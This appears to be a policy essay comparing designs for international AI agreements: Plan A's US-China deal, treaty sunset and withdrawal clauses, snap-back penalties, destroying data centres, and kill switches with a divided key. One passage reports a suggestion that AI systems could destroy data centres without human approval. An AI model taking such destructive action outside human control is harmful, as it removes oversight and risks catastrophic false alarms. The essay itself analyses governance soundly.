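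Plan A, from Daniel Kokotajlo and colleagues at the AI Futures Project, proposes a deal between the United States and China that would prevent a rapid intelligence explosion and publish frontier training methods. It tries to make a breakup of the deal survivable, and its principles include keeping progress reversible. According to 80,000 Hours' *AI 2027's author returns with a plan to change the ending*, a rival would hold kill switches for chips built after the deal.

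Forethought's *Plan A's problem with dry tinder* points out how much would remain if this failed. Under the plan, the world's compute would grow about a hundredfold by 2033, and its authors estimate that each tenfold increase makes an intelligence explosion about five times faster. The speed-up would be

$$5^2 = 25$$

so an explosion that would have taken a year could take about two weeks. By 2040 another hundredfold increase would raise the factor to about 600. Nobody has evidence from anything close to these conditions, so the figures are rough. But the direction is plausible, and a country that broke the deal could also use every published method that the deal had banned. For someone who thinks AI is already almost certain to cause a catastrophe, this adds little danger. For someone who puts the risk at 10%, a failed deal could be much worse than no deal.

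### Sunset dates

Finke (2026), in *International Agreements to Limit Frontier AI*, examined treaties on nuclear weapons, biological weapons and the environment. None sets conditions for ending the whole treaty. They mostly deal with a member that wants to leave before the treaty has achieved its purpose.

Finke recommends a fixed term for an agreement that limits training, during which a new organisation would work out the conditions for continuing development safely. Everyone can tell when a fixed term has ended, and members are more willing to accept limits they know will end. But companies also know in advance when to have new data centres ready and when to lobby against renewal.

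Tying the date to an event can be worse, as the railway law shows, because the event may be delayed for years or never happen. MacAskill partly avoids this problem by adding 2045 as a latest date. The Iran agreement had a different flaw. The Europeans' power to restore sanctions would have expired on 18 October 2025, and having to use it by then left less room for talks.

### Leaving

Under the Vienna Convention on the Law of Treaties, a treaty without an exit clause normally gives members no right to leave, unless they meant to allow withdrawal or the nature of the treaty implies it. Members can still end the treaty if they all agree. Finke thinks leaving out an exit clause may backfire, because a state that changes its mind about AI and can't leave is more likely to cheat.

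Finke would allow members to withdraw in extraordinary circumstances with four months' notice. The fastest-built frontier data centre so far took about that long, so if a country outside the agreement began building one, members could leave in time to stay ahead. Of 86 sampled agreements, 28% had notice periods of four months or less.

Article XV of the draft treaty in *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* requires a state to give twelve months' notice before leaving. The state would also have to hand over or permanently disable its large chip clusters and chipmaking equipment, under inspection. Other members could still act against it if they had credible evidence that it was trying to build superintelligence. These terms make leaving far less attractive. But a powerful state that was angry enough to leave would probably refuse to hand over its chips, and enforcing the treaty could then mean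 war.

A supermajority rule could stop a new leader from ending an arrangement alone. If the rule applied among member states, it could trap a country in a project that had started to abuse its power, and a great power could still leave despite it. A domestic rule seems more promising. Since late 2023, American law has barred the president from leaving NATO without an act of Congress or the approval of two-thirds of the Senate. Congress could protect an AI treaty in the same way, although a president could still stop cooperating without formally withdrawing.

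### Dividing or destroying the assets

Members could agree in advance who keeps the chips if the project breaks up, which would give them less to fight over. But a member promised a generous share would have a reason to break it up. Agreeing to destroy the chips instead would remove that reason, provided someone was willing to do it.

Under Plan A, the United States would build its new data centres in Mongolia, within China's reach, and China would build its own in Canada. If the deal failed, both countries would destroy the new chips and fall back on "cold storage", smaller stocks that reflect the balance before the deal. *Five Counterintuitive Insights from Plan A*, by one of the plan's authors, argues that distant sites would make it more likely that the two sides would fight over the data centres, or that neither would bother to destroy them.

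Forethought doubts that a government would actually destroy both countries' data centres. If the United States broke the deal, China would have to choose between racing with its data centres intact and losing them along with the American ones. In 2040 China would have a little over half as much compute as the United States, but only a tenth as much after the destruction. The United States could also copy its weights and methods elsewhere before the attack, so destroying the chips wouldn't restore the balance of knowledge.

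Forethought suggests that AI systems could carry out the attack without human approval. This would make the threat more credible, but a false alarm could then destroy much of the world's economy. A critical essay, *AI 2040*, objects that Plan A describes this stand-off in detail but says almost nothing about how its members would make decisions. They would need a way to settle ordinary disputes before anyone used the kill switches.

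### Penalties that return automatically

Sanctions on Iran would return thirty days after a complaint unless the Security Council voted to keep them lifted. Any permanent member could veto that vote, so Russia and China couldn't use their own vetoes to stop the sanctions from returning. An AI agreement could similarly cut off rented compute after a complaint unless members voted to continue it. This is better than a penalty that needs unanimous support, because a violator usually has allies that could block it.

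The procedure worked as designed in 2025, but Iran then stopped cooperating with inspectors. Reimposing all the restrictions at once leaves little to threaten afterwards. Restoring them a few at a time would be safer, because the violator would still have benefits to lose. Inspections should continue during any penalty, because they are most useful when trust is lowest.

### Easy to stop or easy to leave

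Easy reversal protects countries from a partner that abuses its power, but it also makes every promise less valuable. Plan A's authors put the chance that an international slowdown breaks down or degrades within ten years at about 50%. If the risk were the same every year, it would be

$$1 - 0.5^{1/10} \approx 6.7\%$$

Suppose, with invented numbers, that an ally can spend 10 on a shared data centre that returns 2 a year while the arrangement lasts. If the arrangement has a 6.7% chance of ending each year, it lasts about 15 years on average and the ally gets back 30. If easier exit raised that chance to 25%, the arrangement would last about four years on average, and the ally would get back 8 and do better to keep its money.

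MacAskill's 2026 design deals with this by making it easier to stop the AI than to change the treaty. Its kill switches and divided key can halt the AI, whereas amending the treaty takes two-thirds of the votes. The arrangement is also temporary, because the first project to build AGI could become something like a world government, and people will be better at designing one after they have thought about it for longer, with help from advanced AI (Forethought, *AGI and World Government*, 2026).

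The draft treaty has no clause on withdrawal or dissolution, so an unhappy partner would probably have no legal right to leave. The United States might be able to give itself that right, since on one reading of the voting rules it could amend the treaty alone. The project would own the models, but the draft doesn't specify who would own them if the project ended.

The divided key, which takes six of the nine founders to use, would settle part of this by default. If the founders split five to four, neither group could unlock the weights, and both would lose the model unless someone had kept an unlocked copy. If they split six to three, the larger group could keep using the model without the others. If American negotiators asked for a veto over the key to avoid being left out, they should have to accept in return a dissolution clause that keeps the weights locked until the members agree on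 what to do with them.
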